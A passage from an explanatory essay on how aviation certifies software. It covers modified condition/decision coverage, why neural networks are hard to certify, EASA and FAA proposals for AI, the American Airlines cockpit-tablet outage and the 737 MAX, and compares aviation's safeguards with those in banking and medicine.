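The level A test requirement is called modified condition/decision coverage. Take an invented rule for thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. They may open only if the pilot has pulled the lever (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) are on the ground. The decision is "A and (B or C)". With T for true and F for false, four tests are enough:

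| Test | Lever (A) | Left wheels (B) | Right wheels (C) | Reversers may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | T | T | F | Yes |
| FTF | F | T | F | No |
| TFF | T | F | F | No |
| TFT | T | F | T | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in the lever, and the result changes. The result also changes between TTF and TFF, which differ only in the left wheels, and between TFF and TFT, which differ only in the right wheels. Testing every combination would take eight tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten separate conditions typically needs 11 tests instead of 1,024.

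Level B requires only that the decision come out both true and false, so TTF and FTF would be enough. If a programmer had forgotten the right wheels and written "A and B", both tests would still pass, but TFT would fail.

Even the level A tests can miss an error. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C". All four tests would still give the correct results, but the reversers could open whenever the right wheels touched the ground, even if the pilot had not pulled the lever. A test derived from the requirement, with both sets of wheels down and the lever untouched, would catch this. Coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise the code, so it cannot replace a good requirement.

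### Reusing commercial software

DO-178C allows a manufacturer to use software written for other markets, but the software has to meet the same objectives as new code. A commercial operating system usually lacks the necessary written requirements, test records and links between them. The manufacturer can reconstruct these, but that may cost more than writing a smaller program. It can also try to rely on the product's service record, if it can show that the same version ran for long enough in similar conditions and that somebody recorded the faults.

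Another option is to confine the commercial software to a partition, a section of the computer from which it cannot interfere with anything else. The commercial software can then have a lower level than the software outside its partition, but the mechanism that separates them needs the same level as the highest-level software it protects.

Some suppliers do this work once and sell the result. Wind River, for example, sells a version of VxWorks, its operating system for many kinds of equipment, with certification evidence for aircraft. This is a retrofit, but it goes further than the banks' cloud contracts because an aircraft manufacturer needs evidence about the code itself.

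### Why a neural network does not fit

A neural network has no comparable list of conditions. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and repeats this through many layers. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. Coverage then doesn't distinguish a thorough set of tests from a poor one.

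Engineers could treat each neuron as a condition and look for tests in which it alone changes the result. But they couldn't tell whether the change was right, because no requirement specifies what a particular neuron is for. The weights come from training data, and a person cannot trace any one of them to a requirement such as "the reversers must stay closed in flight".

Testing the finished network as a whole can show that it meets modest safety targets, but not the strictest ones. Authorities expect major failures to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and catastrophic ones less than once in a billion. A system must run without failure for about three times that long to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the target. For major failures, that is 300,000 hours, which 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day would complete in 300 days. For catastrophic failures, it is 3 billion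 hours, which would take 10,000 aircraft 82 years at the same daily rate.

Ordinary software cannot pass that test either. Instead of a measured failure rate, authorities accept evidence about how people specified, built and checked the software. Much of that evidence does not exist for a neural network.

### What the authorities have proposed

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has, separately from how much harm a failure could do. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems take some decisions or actions themselves under human oversight, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention (EASA, 2026). A level 1 system can still be dangerous, for example if it advises a pilot to land on an occupied runway.

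EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. The comment period closed in March, but EASA had not responded to the comments by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance that explores level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The guidance prepares for later rules and does not permit such systems in airliners.

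The FAA began with individual projects instead of general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The first example in Bezzecchi et al. is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software is level D. Collins gave the FAA details of the network's design, training data, operating limits and test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules.

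| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | General rules first, with special conditions for early projects | Individual projects first, standards later |
| First uses | Assistance and cooperation under human oversight | Less critical functions, such as altitude advice |
| Evidence | Representative, traceable data; independent tests; resistance to small changes in input; explanations for users; monitoring in service | Accuracy, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to input and complete data, measured on the finished model |
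| Excluded at first | Levels A and B; learning during operation | Learning during operation |

A draft international standard for machine learning has similar limits. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) confined its first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, up to level C. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses more on how developers build a model than on how the finished model behaves. Bezzecchi and both colleagues work for aircraft or equipment manufacturers, one of them for Collins, so they have an interest in a workable approval route. But their account of the exclusions is consistent with EASA's statement to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it was initially limiting how critical an AI system could be and barring continuous learning in safety-related systems.

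Under EASA's guidance, a change to the computer that runs a model also requires the developer to work out which evidence is still valid. Hospitals and banks rarely have that protection when a supplier updates an AI scribe or agent.

### Tablets in the cockpit

Apple released the iPad in 2010, and by 2011 American pilots were using it for charts. Pilots could adopt it this quickly because they carry it aboard. It is not part of the aircraft's approved design, so neither the tablet nor its operating system has to meet DO-178C.

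The airline still needs the FAA's authorisation. It must show that the tablet does not interfere with the aircraft's electronics, keeps working if the cabin loses pressure and does not block the controls when mounted. It also needs trained crews and a backup, and typically tries the tablets for about six months before giving up paper. The FAA limits this route to software whose failure would have a minor effect or none, such as manuals and charts. Software whose failure could do more harm needs design approval.

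American Airlines had replaced the paper in all its cockpits by June 2013. Each pilot's bag had weighed about 35 pounds, and the airline expected to save $1.2 million a year in fuel.

On 28 April 2015 the chart app shut down on many of the airline's tablets, delaying dozens of flights. The database contained two copies of a chart for Reagan National Airport in Washington, and the app could not handle the duplicate. Pilots had to delete and reinstall the app, and some aircraft returned to the gate to get an internet connection.

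Two tablets in a cockpit protect well against a flat battery. If each fails independently on one flight in 1,000, both fail on one flight in a million. But a faulty database can disable both at once, along with the tablets in hundreds of other aircraft. Paper charts could not fail this way. Nobody was hurt, so the incident is consistent with the FAA's view of the risk. The fault was in aviation's own chart data, so the incident is not good evidence that a consumer default carried over.

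### Entry through less critical tasks

General products and techniques seem to enter aviation through tasks that officials regard as less critical. The FAA deliberately starts with such tasks. Unmanned Airspace quotes the agency's plan to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones, without the assurance that a passenger airline would need. The American manufacturers' association, AIA, also wants regulators to start small. The tablet and the Collins network are different kinds of evidence, though, because airlines bought the tablet as a consumer product, whereas Collins built its network for one aviation task and borrowed only the technique.

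AI may also enter the sector through engineers' office work. One finalist in EASA's recent AI competition helps engineers with certification paperwork. EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. This is sensible if people really do the checking, but in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, people checked routine output poorly after dozens of approvals.

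A task can also be more dangerous than it looks. In 2004 an MK Airlines cargo jet crashed on take-off from Halifax, Canada, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators concluded that the crew had probably used the previous flight's weight when calculating take-off speeds and thrust on a laptop. The program calculated correctly, but the aircraft was far heavier than the weight entered. American medicine has a similar problem classifying scribes, which count as documentation although doctors rely on the notes.

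### Delay, expense and a grade set too low

One drawback of aviation's caution is delay. Personal computers with multi-core processors, which run several tasks at once, went on sale in 2005. In September 2024, Collins announced the first FAA approval of a cockpit display using all the cores of such a processor, according to Seapower's *RTX’s Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024). Part of the delay was justified, because cores that share memory can slow each other down unpredictably.

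Whole aircraft also take years to certify. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing's 737 MAX 7 received its certificate in August 2026 after more than eight years. In June, the FAA proposed writing frequently granted exemptions and special conditions into its general rules, so that manufacturers would not have to negotiate them each time. Software accounts for only some of these delays.

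Evidence is also expensive when few customers share the cost. If it costs $10 million to certify a display and the manufacturer sells 2,000, certification adds $5,000 to the cost of each one. Bezzecchi et al. warn that having to satisfy the FAA and EASA separately could make machine learning uneconomic, including for uses that would improve safety.

The system can fail even after all this work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The software worked as specified, so more coverage tests would probably not have prevented the crashes. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval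 work to Boeing employees.

### Conditions that banking and medicine share

Aviation regulators have the most influence before an aircraft enters service, because the manufacturer cannot earn money from it until they approve it. Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, so regulators can study each design closely. After a crash, investigators independent of the regulator publish the causes, so other manufacturers and airlines can correct the same weakness.

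| Condition | Large airliners | Banking | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | An authority approves the design | Banks mostly validate their own models | Authorities review many devices, but not most American scribes |
| Few makers | Two dominate | Many banks, but few core software providers | Many hospitals and device makers |
| Public investigation | Independent and routine after crashes | Public reports on some failures; examinations confidential | Many hospital reviews confidential; England has a national investigator |

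Medicine has the approval process most like aviation's, at least for products that count as devices. Banking is closer to aviation than medicine is in having few suppliers, at least for small banks' core software. But having few suppliers helps only if an official can inspect them and refuse a product, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how an authority can come to rely on a supplier's judgment.

Public investigation would be easier to copy than approval of every product, because officials would not have to decide in advance which tools are dangerous. The SEC's account of Knight Capital's failure is detailed enough for other firms to learn from. Errors in medical notes are harder to investigate, since people may never connect a patient's illness with a sentence written months earlier. Airliners carry recorders to make failures easier to trace, and EASA's guidance asks developers to record data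 from AI systems for accident investigations. A hospital whose AI scribe deletes the audio by default has no equivalent record.
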